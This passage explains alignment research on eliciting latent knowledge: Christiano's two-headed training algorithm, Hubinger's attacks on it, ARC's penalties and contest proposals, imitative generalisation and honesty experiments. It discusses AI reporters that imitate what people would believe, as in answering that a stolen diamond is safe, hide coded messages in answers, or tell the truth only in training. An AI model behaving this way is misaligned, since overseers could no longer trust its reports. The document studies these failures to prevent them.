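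To estimate k, Christiano compared two ways of arriving at correct English by chance. One is to pick a translating head at random, which succeeds with probability 2^(−10,000). The other is to pick a world at random and see how its people answer questions. If the two are equally likely to succeed, k is 10,000, and the second stage costs N/2 − 10,000 bits. The total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

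which is exactly what the imitator costs.

The estimate of k is the weakest step. One reader thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the two heads, which would leave the two-headed network 1,000 bits behind. Christiano stood by 10,000 because the estimate doesn't depend on the imitating head's complexity. But he accepted that the argument fails if random worlds are more likely than random heads to produce correct language. As a deliberately silly example, he imagined simulating physics from the big bang until language users evolved and took over the world. Agreement would then be less of a coincidence, so it would save fewer bits. He thought such cases would be fine if developers combined the algorithm with iterated amplification, in which people answer hard questions with help from copies of the model, but he didn't work this out.

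The saving can't exceed 10,000 bits either. A network can always make its heads agree by building a second copy of the translation into the part that the imitating head uses, which takes about as many bits as the translation itself. The condition can therefore offset the bits used for the translation, but no more. Christiano concluded that his algorithm could only "level the playing field". Two imitating heads also take about N + 1,000 bits, since the network can specify one head and use it twice, so developers need something else to break the tie.

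### A second labelling process

Christiano proposed to break it with two labelling processes. In the simple process, one person answers. The complex process uses more evidence and help from machine-learning systems. Developers would build a small dataset on which they believe the simple process is right, and a large dataset that adds some cases where the complex process has revealed an error in the simple one. The added cases might equal 10% of the small dataset, and some could be hypothetical.

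The agreement condition uses the small dataset, while the first head has to fit the large one. Suppose the large dataset includes a case where a blackmailer fooled the person answering, but the complex process found his message. A head that predicts the simple process gets this case wrong.

However, a head that predicts the complex process gets cases of blackmail right, so adding correctly labelled ones to ordinary training isn't enough. Christiano assumed that predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits and predicting the complex one takes 2,000, so a network trained in the ordinary way could switch to the complex process with 1,000 extra bits. Translating would take 9,000 extra bits. The two-stage procedure changes this comparison by offsetting the bits that translation needs.

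Each head could translate, predict the simple process or predict the complex process, which gives nine possible pairs. The table shows their total cost.

| First head (fits the large dataset) | Second head | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Translates | Predicts the simple process | N + 1,000 |
| Translates | Predicts the complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Translates | Translates | N + 10,000 |
| Predicts the complex process | Predicts the simple process | At least N + 2,000, less what agreement saves |
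| Predicts the complex process | Predicts the complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts the complex process | Translates | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts the simple process | Any of the three | Does not fit the large dataset |

Christiano wanted the pair in the top row. On these figures, it takes 1,000 fewer bits to specify than most of the other pairs, so the simplicity prior favors it over them by a factor of 2^1,000. Developers would use its first head to answer questions, so any pair whose first head translates would be acceptable.

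In the dangerous pair, the first head predicts the complex process and the second predicts the simple one. This pair loses only if agreement between the two processes saves it less than 1,000 bits. Christiano expected the saving to be small because the processes would usually agree in almost any world, so their agreement gives little information about people.

He called his assumptions "somewhat heroic". The small dataset must be rich enough to determine all 10,000 bits of the translation, although it contains only questions that one person can answer reliably. The complex process must also be harder to predict than the simple one. His best reason to expect this was that the complex process would use assistants as large as the network. The network can't simulate something its own size, so it would need a less direct method, such as working out the equilibrium of a game between several copies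 of itself. His biggest concern was that a network might need similar tricks to predict even the simple process efficiently. Some combination outside the table might also do better than all nine pairs.

The reader who raised the problem of open questions also doubted the assumption about the small dataset. If developers include only answers they are highly confident about, the dataset will mostly cover closed questions of fact, which might not determine everything a useful translating head needs.

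### The training objective

Nobody could carry out the two-stage procedure literally, since finding one agreeing human model would take around 2^10,000 attempts. Christiano therefore turned it into a quantity that gradient descent could try to increase. Let θ₀ be the network's initial parameters, θ₁ the parameters after the first stage and θ₂ the final ones. Leaving out constants, the objective is

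L(θ₂) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−λC(θ₂′) − ‖θ₂′ − θ₁‖²) dθ₂′

- L(θ₂) is the log probability that the first head gives to the training answers.
- The two squared distances, one for each stage, take the place of bit counts.
- C(θ₂) is the average disagreement between the heads on the trusted dataset. The large constant λ makes disagreement expensive, but it has to be finite so that gradient descent has a smooth quantity to work with.
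- The integral adds up the possible completions θ₂′ of the first stage, giving most weight to those that lie close to θ₁ and make the heads agree. If there are few of them, the integral is small and its logarithm is a large negative number. Subtracting it raises the total, which is how the network receives its refund.

A simplicity prior could in principle find this saving without a special objective. The network would store the result of the first stage together with the instruction "complete this so that the heads agree". But it would then have to solve a very hard search problem for every question. Christiano's version does the search during training instead.

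Training still takes a lot of computation, because each candidate for θ₁ has a different integral, and computing it requires another round of optimisation. Christiano was fairly optimistic about this because he expected the best completions to change slowly as θ₁ changes. Training could then alternate between small updates to θ₁ and to the completions instead of starting over. Generative adversarial networks rely on the same assumption, with developers alternating updates between a network that produces fake data and one trained to detect it. Christiano also suggested compressing the individual steps of gradient descent rather than the whole network, which he thought would make a fast method more likely.

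One reader suspected that the objective was highest when θ₁ and θ₂ were equal, which would make the two stages pointless. Christiano replied that placing θ₁ halfway between θ₀ and θ₂ is at least better. Moving a parameter by 1 in a single stage gives a squared distance of 1, but moving it by half in each stage gives 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2. This answers the objection, but his argument also requires the human model to be learned only in the second stage, and penalizing squared distance favors making half of every parameter's change in the first.

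Another reader asked why the first stage should contain any of the world model. That stage could hold only the heads and leave everything else to the second. No parameter would then belong to both stages, so there would be nothing to split in half.

### Conditions a network can choose for itself

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger analysed the algorithm as a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender proposes a prior under which the question-answerer should do at least as well as the imitator, and the attacker looks for an unintended model that does better. He considered only whether the algorithm removes the imitator's advantage, and set aside the second labelling process.

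In his version, θ₁ and θ₂ are separate groups of parameters. The intended θ₁ contains both heads and a world model with a hole where the human model belongs, and θ₂ fills the hole. Write h* for the simplest human model that makes the heads agree, and C for length in bits. The condition refunds roughly C(h*), so the question-answerer catches up with the imitator if

C(f₊) ≤ C(h*)

Here f₊ is the translating function. The defender hopes that even the simplest person who uses English correctly takes at least as many bits to describe as a translation of English. The calculation assumes that the simplest agreeing human model accounts for most of the probability of agreement. Christiano conjectured that this assumption is never wrong by more than a constant factor, but he had no proof and no estimate of the factor.

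Hubinger then replaced the pair of answering heads with one head that answers and another that outputs true or false. The procedure keeps a second-stage choice only if the second head, the check, outputs true on the whole dataset. The two formulations are equivalent, since a network can always make a pair of heads agree exactly when some check passes. But the new version makes it obvious that a network can impose any condition on its second stage by specifying only the condition, not how to meet it. Agreement between translation and imitation is one such condition, and most of Hubinger's attacks use a different one.

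### Splitting the bits

The simplest problem concerns the division between the stages. The defender assumed that leaving exactly the human model for the second stage adds no penalty. A rival arrangement can spread the same computation evenly over all the parameters, and a squared-distance prior penalizes this less, as in the example of moving one parameter in two half-steps. Under an absolute-distance prior, the advantage would disappear.

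Hubinger had no satisfactory solution, but he suggested an architecture in which both groups of parameters can grow during training and each extra parameter adds the same penalty. He didn't think this would be very hard to build.

### Cheaper conditions

The next rival is an imitator that leaves its entire world model to the second stage and requires only that the world model be logically consistent. This condition is short to state but rules out a huge number of possible world models, so the second stage needs much less information to specify one, even though the rival hasn't learned to translate anything.

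The question-answerer can also require both consistency and agreement, but this is enough only if the two savings don't overlap. Suppose consistency already settles 4,000 of the 10,000 bits about language. Agreement then saves only 6,000 more, leaving the question-answerer 4,000 bits longer than a model that uses consistency alone. Hubinger called this the composition problem. A second problem is that the translation belongs to the first stage, so knowing that the world model is consistent can't shorten it.

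His proposed fix adds more stages. Consistency would come first, then the translation, which could use it, and then the agreement condition. He hadn't fully worked this out, and he warned that the conditions could be extremely hard to implement in machine learning.

A stronger rival uses the training data to specify its world model. Suppose the second part of each recording is predictable from the first. The rival can then require its world model to predict the end of every recording in the dataset from the beginning. This condition takes few bits to state, but a world model that meets it must already contain most of what the dataset can teach, probably including how people use words. The rival needs almost no further bits to specify this knowledge, so agreement can save almost none. Hubinger called this dataset conditioning and considered it probably the most fatal problem for Christiano's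 original version.

### Checking every possible input

Dataset conditioning works because the check runs on the training data, which leaks information about that data into the prior. Hubinger's fix was to require the check to pass on every possible input. Training can't cover every input, but an adversary, a second network that searches for inputs on which the check fails, might approximate this requirement.

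A rival can now require good predictions only on real inputs, since no world model can predict the end of an arbitrary string, so it needs a test for which inputs are real. Hubinger thought this test would plausibly take about as many bits as the world model itself, which would remove the benefit, because knowing which recordings could occur requires knowing how the world works.

He did find a less demanding test that could separate real inputs from invented ones. With a digital signature, anyone who has the public key can check that a document is genuine, but only the owner of the matching private key can sign new ones. Suppose the dataset contains a public key and documents signed with the private one. The rival's condition requires good predictions only for documents with a valid signature. An adversary that has seen the dataset can present the genuine documents but can't forge others,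 so the world model must again learn from the training data to meet the condition. If people wrote the signed documents, the world model will learn a good deal about their language.

The rival would gain nothing from a perfect adversary, which could produce every possible signed string, or from one that has never seen the dataset, which couldn't produce any. Hubinger preferred to keep the dataset from the adversary, but he doubted that developers could train one that way.

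Checking every input also makes the question-answerer more complex. A person wouldn't understand what was happening on most strange inputs, so the network shouldn't force its translation to agree with them there. It therefore needs a rule for which questions a person should understand. The obvious rule is circular, and a better one takes extra bits to specify. An ordinary imitator needs no such rule. Hubinger had no solution to this understandability problem, but he thought it the most likely of the remaining problems to turn out harmless, because it seemed to him that a simple rule should exist.

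### Changing the people instead of the heads

The remaining attacks alter the human model and leave both heads as the defender designed them. Agreement is easier to achieve in a simpler world, so the second stage may select a human model in which people never bring about some complicated event. Hubinger's example is a person who lives for a million years. The dataset doesn't show what such a person would do, and describing it would take many bits. A human model in which people never choose to live that long doesn't need those bits and still fits the data.

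A network with this defect would translate faithfully from a world model that wrongly excludes an event, rather than imitate a human. If none of the training recordings contained blackmail, for example, the second stage might settle on a world model in which people never blackmail anyone. The network would then deny the threat to Alice because its world model no longer predicted it.

Christiano had foreseen that training might make the heads agree by simplifying the world. His remedy was a stop-gradient, which makes gradient descent treat the translating head's answers as fixed when it reduces disagreement. Training then has to make the imitating head match those answers and can't make the answers easier. He was uneasy about this method because it no longer corresponds to a simple random procedure, and he saw no way to analyse it by counting bits.

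Hubinger's solution is to have the translating head use one draw of the human model and the imitating head use a new one, so changing the new draw can't simplify the answers that draw has to match. He calculated that this gives the correct human model a factor-of-two advantage over its event-avoiding rival, though a complicated enough event could still overcome it. He suspected that repeating the construction would make the factor as large as developers wanted, but he hadn't done the analysis. The procedure also draws uniformly from all possible models at one point, which is probably impossible with neural networks. He hoped an ordinary stop-gradient would have the same effect, but had no strong reason to believe it would.

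He called the last attack "rocks for brains". If the network exempts questions that people don't understand, the simplest way to pass the check is to model people who understand nothing. Every question is then exempt, and the heads never have to agree. Such a human model might take only ten bits to describe. It can't fit the training data, but it doesn't have to, because the number of bits the question-answerer gets back is the length of the simplest human model that passes the check. If that length falls from 10,000 bits to ten, the question-answerer is almost 10,000 bits behind again.

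A modified version does fit the data. It keeps whatever the network needs to answer questions about people, and uses a model of a person who understands nothing for all other questions. It can predict Alice's commute without representing anything she believes about chemistry, so it is shorter than the correct human model.

Hubinger considered the attack essentially fatal to the version that checks every input. To get around it, the network would need to identify, without consulting the human model, a large set of questions that people answer correctly. He suggested "basic" facts about the world, which he didn't think would be very difficult to define. Until someone defines them, developers have to choose between running the check on the dataset, which allows dataset conditioning, and running it on every input, which allows rocks for brains.

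### Whether the condition does anything useful

A commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that the agreement condition helps. Suppose each function has only one setting of the parameters. Forcing two heads to compute the same function then amounts to choosing one head and copying it. In a real network, many settings compute the same function, so the condition favours functions that are likely to come up twice. A function with probability 1/100 would come up in both heads with probability 1/10,000. The commenter concluded that the algorithm just doubles the strength of the network's existing prior on the heads, which would make the problem worse by favouring simple functions even more.

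Hubinger replied that this describes only one way of dividing the parameters, in which the first stage fixes the shared computation and the second fills in the heads. In the intended arrangement, the first stage fixes the heads, and the condition acts on the human model they share. The translating and imitating functions are different because they would give different answers with most human models, and they give the same answers only when the human model is accurate enough.

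The commenter then asked whether agreement would limit the network to human knowledge, so that it would have to say it can't translate a German phrase if the person doesn't know German. Hubinger said no, because the heads have to agree only where the person understands the question. The commenter pointed out that a network could save bits by replacing the understandability rule with a check that always passes. Hubinger agreed that this shortens the first stage, but said it also removes the saving in the second stage, and the result is the ordinary imitator. Which model is shorter overall depends on whether the second stage saves at least as many bits as the translation and the rule together require. The commenter still didn't see why it would, but accepted that Hubinger could leave this open.

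The exchange clarifies how the algorithm works but not whether its figures are realistic. That depends on how much information about language the agreement condition supplies that no simpler condition would, and neither Christiano nor Hubinger had measured this in a network.

### From the two heads to later work

Christiano thought almost none of the algorithm's specifics were likely to last, and promised a simpler version with working code if the ideas proved important. Soon afterwards, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he wrote that he had probably avoided neither predictable errors nor the reuse of human models, but he remained reasonably optimistic that some approach could deal with both.

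Hubinger also ended up optimistic, in his case because the exercise convinced him that researchers had explored very few of the possible ways to train a network. He wanted a prior that survived all the known attacks before anyone tried to turn it into a loss function.

A simpler experiment would not have to wait for that. The same two-stage procedure can look for the second-simplest solution to any problem, because it rewards a pair of solutions that agree on the training data but would disagree if the rest of the network were different. One researcher suggested using it in image recognition to find the second-simplest way to recognise a dog. This would test whether gradient descent can achieve the offset in complexity that the procedure relies on, without anyone having to decide what counts as an honest answer.

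The vault report by Christiano and colleagues contains a related idea. To make training favour honest reporters, they consider penalising a reporter that would work with many different predictors. Similarly, in Christiano's two-headed algorithm, the translation makes up for its added complexity because it works with so few human models.

ARC's more recent plan is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimate has to stay accurate even as the model is trained to lower it. ARC wants to calculate it from the model's parameters, at least as accurately as by running the model on random samples. For multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output this way. This research tries to measure a model's dangerous behaviour without first getting the model to report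 what it knows, so it doesn't repair the two-headed algorithm.

Developers now pretrain a language model and then fine-tune it, which would make the algorithm harder to apply than it was in Christiano's example. The algorithm has to fix the translation before the network learns how people answer questions. A pretrained model has already learned that from its training text, so if developers added the two heads during fine-tuning, the translation would no longer save any bits. They would have to impose the agreement condition during pretraining, which is by far the most expensive part of training.

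## Other ways to make imitation harder to learn

A reporter that imitates people has to predict them, so an obvious way to prevent imitation is to keep the network from learning about people. Other measures don't restrict what the network learns, but penalise the reporter for something that imitation requires and question-answering doesn't.

### Hiding information about people

A network whose training data revealed nothing about people would have no model of people to reuse. Christiano accepted in 2021 that this would break the reuse argument, but he expected information about people to leak in. Anything people have made contains clues about how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. Even footage of an empty street shows doors, signs and parking spaces. The network could use these clues to predict people's answers, while a translation might not need them. Christiano thought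 a moderate leak might be harmless, but it might also produce a policy somewhere between answering and imitating.

Hiding information does not make it harder for a network to learn to imitate people by way of predicted observations. For this kind of imitation, the network only needs to know how the labellers understand the world, which it can learn from the training answers. For example, if labellers answer that the diamond is safe whenever the camera shows a diamond, their answers teach the network how people interpret footage.

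Christiano also disliked making safety depend on a fixed set of secrets while networks keep getting better at inferring hidden information. He preferred to make the training process hard to predict by including other machine-learning systems in it. Developers can make those systems more capable as the network improves, but they can't make people harder to predict. He said he would return to hiding information if every other approach failed.

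In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant had already made a broader case for doing without human models. They imagine an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers run it on invented data and like the design. Their approval is decent evidence that the design is good if the system knows nothing about people, but weaker evidence if the system can predict what reviewers will approve. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes the score a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject.

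They also worry that a bug could do more damage in a system that models people accurately, because such a system is close to one that can manipulate them. These arguments are about how far people can trust a system's output, and would hold even if hiding information did not make training favour the question-answerer.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that human models are hard to avoid. A transport system is for people, so its specification has to include something about them, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of their designers. They suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Developers have mostly started from language models trained on human text instead.

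It would also be hard to check that a network has no information about people. Developers could train an adversary to extract facts about people from the network's internal state, and train the network to prevent this. But an adversary that already had those facts would get them right whatever the network contained. If the information were a random number, developers could repeat the training with different numbers to get around this, but they can't repeat it in worlds with different people. An adversary with little time or computing power might fail only because the network had scrambled the information rather than removed it.

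A July 2026 article on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method that has been tested, called modular pretraining. It isolates dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and dangerous applications, in modules of a language model that developers can switch off. Knowledge of people would probably be much harder to isolate, because a language model uses it to predict almost every sentence.

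### Penalising complexity and computation

The penalties in the vault report by Christiano and colleagues apply to the reporter, the part of the network that answers questions. Training minimises

total loss = loss on the answers + λR

where R is the penalty and λ sets its strength. When the two policies fit the answers equally well, training favours whichever has the lower R.

Christiano and colleagues tested each penalty on paper, as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The situation doesn't have to be likely, so a counterexample shows only that the method isn't guaranteed to work, which is much weaker evidence than a failure on real networks.

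The simplest penalty is on the reporter's complexity, for example the total size of its parameters. This works only if translating the predictor's representations into answers takes a simpler reporter than imitating how a viewer thinks. With a large enough predictor, translation can become the more complex of the two.

Training could also penalise computation. Before it can answer any question, an imitator has to work out what a viewer would conclude from the footage, while a question-answerer can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, almost any question might involve a large number of them, and looking up the answer becomes slow too. If the imitator's work stays the same while the predictor grows, the imitator eventually becomes faster.

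The imitator's work may not stay the same, because drawing conclusions from evidence can be extremely hard, as when recovering a message from its encrypted form. But the predictor couldn't decrypt the message either, so such cases give the question-answerer no advantage. The penalty needs training questions that the predictor has already solved and that would take an imitator a lot of work. Translation must also save more time than any other shortcut the imitator could take. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone would find such a dataset, and they considered this the most hopeful approach they had examined by then.

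One reader objected that the imitator should grow along with the predictor. The imitators that matter most predict people who have as much AI help as the training budget allows, and a budget large enough for a larger predictor also allows more help. The Alignment Research Center later acknowledged that such an imitator might be too slow or too complex for training to favor it. It still wanted an argument for why, and for how developers could make the difference matter on the training data.

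### Penalising what the reporter reads

The predictor works out what happens before it computes the video. An imitator needs the video, while a question-answerer can stop earlier. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips long after he has gone. The question-answerer can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. The imitator can't report it until the predictor has also computed the rip, because its answer depends on whether a viewer will find out. Developers could let the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, then penalise it for all the computation used to produce them as well as for its own.

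This fails when the reporter can work out what a viewer will believe before it can work out what is true. Suppose the robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he has rigged the camera, the viewer will believe the diamond is safe whether or not he takes it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it has established that the diamond will be there *or* that the viewer will think so. If this shortcut helps during training, the network may learn it, and the reporter will then answer that the diamond is safe even if he steals it.

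The Alignment Research Center's contest drew 197 proposals, and several limited the reporter's access in other ways. Under one proposal, the reporter could read only a small, fixed set of variables for each question. But a predictor might store its information as an unordered list of statements, in which case no fixed set would reliably contain the facts about the diamond. Another proposal was to train many reporters on random subsets of the variables, in the hope that some subsets would be enough for translation but not for imitation. But if imitation needs far fewer variables than translation, nearly every subset that allows translation will also allow imitation.

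Other entrants wanted to compress the predictor's state, keeping what the reporter needs to answer questions and discarding what would reveal the footage. But the best compression might itself imitate people, by working out what a viewer would believe and storing only that. This would take less space because it leaves out everything people don't understand. The Alignment Research Center was not sure that such a compression was computationally feasible, since the most naive version has to list every possible world.

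### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

A reporter that translates a predictor's variables into answers works only with that predictor. It might find out whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give meaningless answers with a different predictor. A reporter that imitates people only has to find the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for this flexibility. Their algorithm searches for a simpler predictor with which the reporter still gives plausible answers. The simpler that predictor is compared with the real one, the larger the penalty.

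An imitator can avoid the penalty by memorising what the real predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when it finds a different one. Memorising takes extra bits, but not many if the predictor is easy to describe. A predictor that applies a few laws of physics to an enormous number of atoms would be easy to describe but hard to translate.

Christiano and colleagues thought that penalising reporters that work with many predictors had significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they said seemed to be the typical case. Contest entrants tried to strengthen the penalty by extending it to reporters that developers could easily adapt to work with many predictors.

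Other entrants proposed penalising a reporter if a second model could use the reporter's internal activity to predict human behaviour. Both proposals fail if the reporter is an obfuscated imitator. Such a reporter gives the same answers as an ordinary imitator, but its workings are too scrambled to be adapted for any other use. Scrambling makes the imitator longer, but it may still be much shorter than a translation.

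### Checking answers against one another

An imitator treats each input separately, so a pattern across many answers may reveal it even when each answer looks reasonable. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose certain plans for guarding the vault repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this corrupts nearby memory, with a 49% chance of tampering with the camera. People notice the repeated access but think the chance of tampering is 1%. There is also a 1% chance that the plan really stops the robber. The diamond therefore looks safe on camera about half the time.

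| Over many such plans | Question-answerer | Human imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Reports that the plan protected the diamond | 1% | 25% |
| Reports both | About 0.5% | Under 1% |
| Would report both if the two were unrelated | About 0.5% | About 6% |

The imitator's answers follow the viewer's reasoning. A viewer who sees the diamond considers tampering and successful protection equally likely, so each accounts for half of the reassuring videos. Either one is enough to explain the video, so the viewer almost never believes both happened. Developers could penalise a reporter whose answers treat two explanations as mutually exclusive without a good reason.

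An imitator could learn to adjust its answers until the suspicious pattern disappears. Running the predictor repeatedly to find where it disagrees with people would be slow. The predictor might be a trillion times as large as the human model, but a model only twice as large as the human one might reveal most of the disagreements. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth, though they called their argument "very far from watertight".

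### Rewarding informative answers

Some contest entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more than the observations do, because only a question-answerer gives different answers for a real diamond and a fake that looks the same on camera.

A reporter's answers can vary without becoming more informative. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the footage. If asked why Alice sent the payment, it would answer "rent" on some inputs and "a loan from a friend" on others. The answers would change with the predictor's state but have nothing to do with the blackmail.

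The largest group of prizewinning proposals tried to reward *useful* variation instead. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter does well if the second AI does. Random answers wouldn't help the second AI much. But a reporter could pass coded information through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions people can't judge. Many entrants foresaw this and restricted the reporter to a few possible answers or required its answers to be consistent.

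To show how these versions could fail, the Alignment Research Center had to assume that a reporter could efficiently hide a code in details that the footage doesn't determine, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can leave out questions about the moon, but whenever someone may have tampered with the camera, the footage also doesn't determine many relevant details. The Center awarded the prizes because it considered this a substantial extra assumption.

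Other entrants changed the training more drastically.

| Proposal | Why it might favour answering | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the predictor's state until one answer changes, rerun the predictor, and check that the other answers change sensibly | A translation reads the facts that cause other facts | The reporter reads a tiny edit as a coded message, and answers as a person would who believed the message |
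| Train reporters for a series of gradually better predictors | Updating a translation slightly should be easier than switching to imitation | The predictor starts to use a completely new method of prediction, and imitation is the easiest way to cover it |
| Let the predictor hand over some of its work to a model that reasons as people do | Only an honest description of the situation would get useful help | The predictor describes an imaginary computer that is running whatever calculation it needs |
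| Train on increasingly careful labellers and extrapolate | The limit of careful judgement is the truth | The reporter predicts a labeller who is more careful than any in the data but still fallible |
| Train in simulations where developers know the truth | Honest answers might carry over to the real world | The translation works only in the simulations |

The proposal to train a series of reporters resembles a hope that the Alignment Research Center found common among machine-learning researchers. They expect a model that becomes honest early in training to stay honest, because every later update is small. The counterexample works even if the predictor changes gradually. The predictor may give a new method of prediction only a little weight at first, but a reporter that translates must become much more complex all at once to cover that method, and adding imitation may be simpler.

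Christiano and colleagues would combine these methods if they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. When reporters disagree, those that report no tampering are more likely to be imitators. This approach stops working if training rewards any reporter for raising false alarms. Another contest proposal took the opposite approach and kept the reporters that agree with the majority, but most reporters will be imitators if imitation is easier to learn.

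### Imitative generalisation

None of the penalties gives people the knowledge that the network has and they lack. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on the problem with Christiano at OpenAI, described a way to give it to them.

Her example is a set of dog photographs labelled by breed, in which every husky is standing on snow. A network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the picture mean "husky", which fits the data perfectly but fails for a husky on grass. People would consider that rule absurd, and imitative generalisation uses their judgement to choose between rules that fit the data equally well.

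Let z be a set of instructions for labelling pictures, x a picture and y its label. The method looks for the instructions

z* = argmax_z [ log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z) ]

Here P_H(z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and P_H(y | x, z) is how likely they consider a label if they assume that the instructions are right. The sum runs over the labelled pictures. The procedure has three steps:

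1. People judge samples of instructions and labels, and developers train models to predict these judgements.
2. A search uses the models to find z*.
3. People read z* and label some of the new pictures, and a further model learns to predict those labels.

Each model only has to imitate people on the kind of case it was trained on, and people do the generalising. The final model still imitates people, but these people have learned what they can from the data. In Alice's case, z might describe the habits of blackmailers, and a labeller who had read it might recognise the "rent" payment as blackmail. The instructions in z also can't give a false account of how people make their predictions, because people predict from z alone.

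If z is text, it could become impossibly long, and words might not convey everything a network has learned about how proteins fold. Barnes therefore suggested that z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A blind person could label photographs with such a network, but could hardly do so from written instructions about individual pixels. However, the notes can be wrong. Calling the snow detector a husky detector fits the training pictures just as well, and only people's sense of what is plausible counts against it.

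Christiano and colleagues argued that this does not solve the original problem, because the z that predicts best may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". They compared the situation to receiving the source code of a simulation of our universe. People could run it and predict any video, but they would still have to find out which parts of the code correspond to the diamond. They might recognise the right correspondence when they saw it, but to train a reporter, developers need a rule for picking it out, and an ordinary search might again find an imitator.

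Christiano and colleagues still thought imitative generalisation could be useful combined with penalties. Suppose a penalty is strong enough that even a bad reporter has to contain a real translation, along with shortcuts that sometimes give wrong answers. People would try to score well under the penalty themselves, and would learn the translation and the shortcuts as separate pieces, so they could keep the translation and drop the shortcuts. The researchers thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for this.

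### From penalties to explanations

In 2021, the approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues was to base a penalty on why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose a reporter answers that the diamond is in the room after ten minutes and still there after eleven. A question-answerer's replies agree because the predictor represents a diamond that stays put, whereas an imitator's replies agree because it searches for a story in which the diamond stays put. Christiano and colleagues couldn't yet define a "reason" precisely enough to build the penalty.

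The Alignment Research Center (ARC) spent the following years on that question. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in the vault report. It now looks for heuristic explanations, which account for a network's behaviour in terms of its parameters without having to prove anything. One intended use is mechanistic anomaly detection, in which developers would explain why the camera normally shows a diamond, then look for cases where it shows one for a different reason.

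The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried a related method for estimating the probability of very rare outputs from small trained language models. The method did better than running the model on randomly sampled inputs, but no better than searching for inputs that produce the rare output. According to *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC made beating random sampling its main goal that year.

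The Alignment Research Center has since moved to simpler networks with random parameters. Using about as much computation as N random samples would take, the algorithm in its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. These networks weren't trained, so it's still unclear whether the method could explain a trained one. None of these experiments tests whether a penalty makes a network answer questions instead of imitating people.

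In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, hopes that explanations of a model's behaviour in training will let developers predict where the model will stop being accurate, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He would then use these predictions to define a better loss. The plan works only if explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

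## Experiments on generalising beyond what the labellers knew

Christiano thought that the experiments he called for in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* could help settle disputes between optimists and pessimists about alignment.

### The French experiment

Christiano's example uses a language model that has learned to predict both English and French but has seen few translations. Developers who read only English fine-tune it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can look up grammar in a textbook and word meanings in a dictionary, so they train the model on questions about both. They can't check answers about tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad.

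The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. The experiment tests whether its answers reflect what it has learned. Bilingual speakers then grade the answers, which nobody could do if the questions required knowledge that no human has. Since some categories are harder than others, Christiano suggested comparing two models on the same category, only one of which had been trained on it.

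He guessed that this simple version would fail. If asked whether an author is angry or sad, the model might reply that "en colère" means "angry". He therefore added training for plausibility. People who don't know French can see that a definition is the wrong kind of answer, even though they can't tell whether an answer about tone is right.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
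| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Not trained |

A model that passes this training either tells the truth about tone or invents convincing answers. It has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions in either case, so Christiano thought that always telling the truth might be the easiest policy to learn. Developers could also check for consistency, for example by asking the model about the same expression in several contexts.

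He wanted only three to five categories, because he thought the real problem might have about that many. People can answer some questions quickly, others only with careful thought, and others only after a thorough analysis has caught their mistakes. They never answer the rest correctly. Developers could train a model on the first three categories, but it would have to generalise to the fourth by itself.

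Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. A commenter roughly estimated the chance of a negative result at more than 80%, expecting training for plausibility to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct. Christiano replied that each new check rules out more bad policies, until only those that could pass any number of checks remain. The result would then depend on whether telling the truth is the easiest of these policies to learn. The commenter thought a range of policies would survive, from completely honest ones to coherent ones that are often wrong.

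Another reader pointed out that training on correct answers about tone also teaches the model more about tone and what people mean by the word. If a model with this training gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and a model without it does so 17% of the time, the second model may have not reported knowledge it had, or it may have had less knowledge. Christiano said he would tentatively call this a negative result, but he wanted to know how the gap changes with model size and what the wrong answers look like.

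### Two kinds of wrong answer

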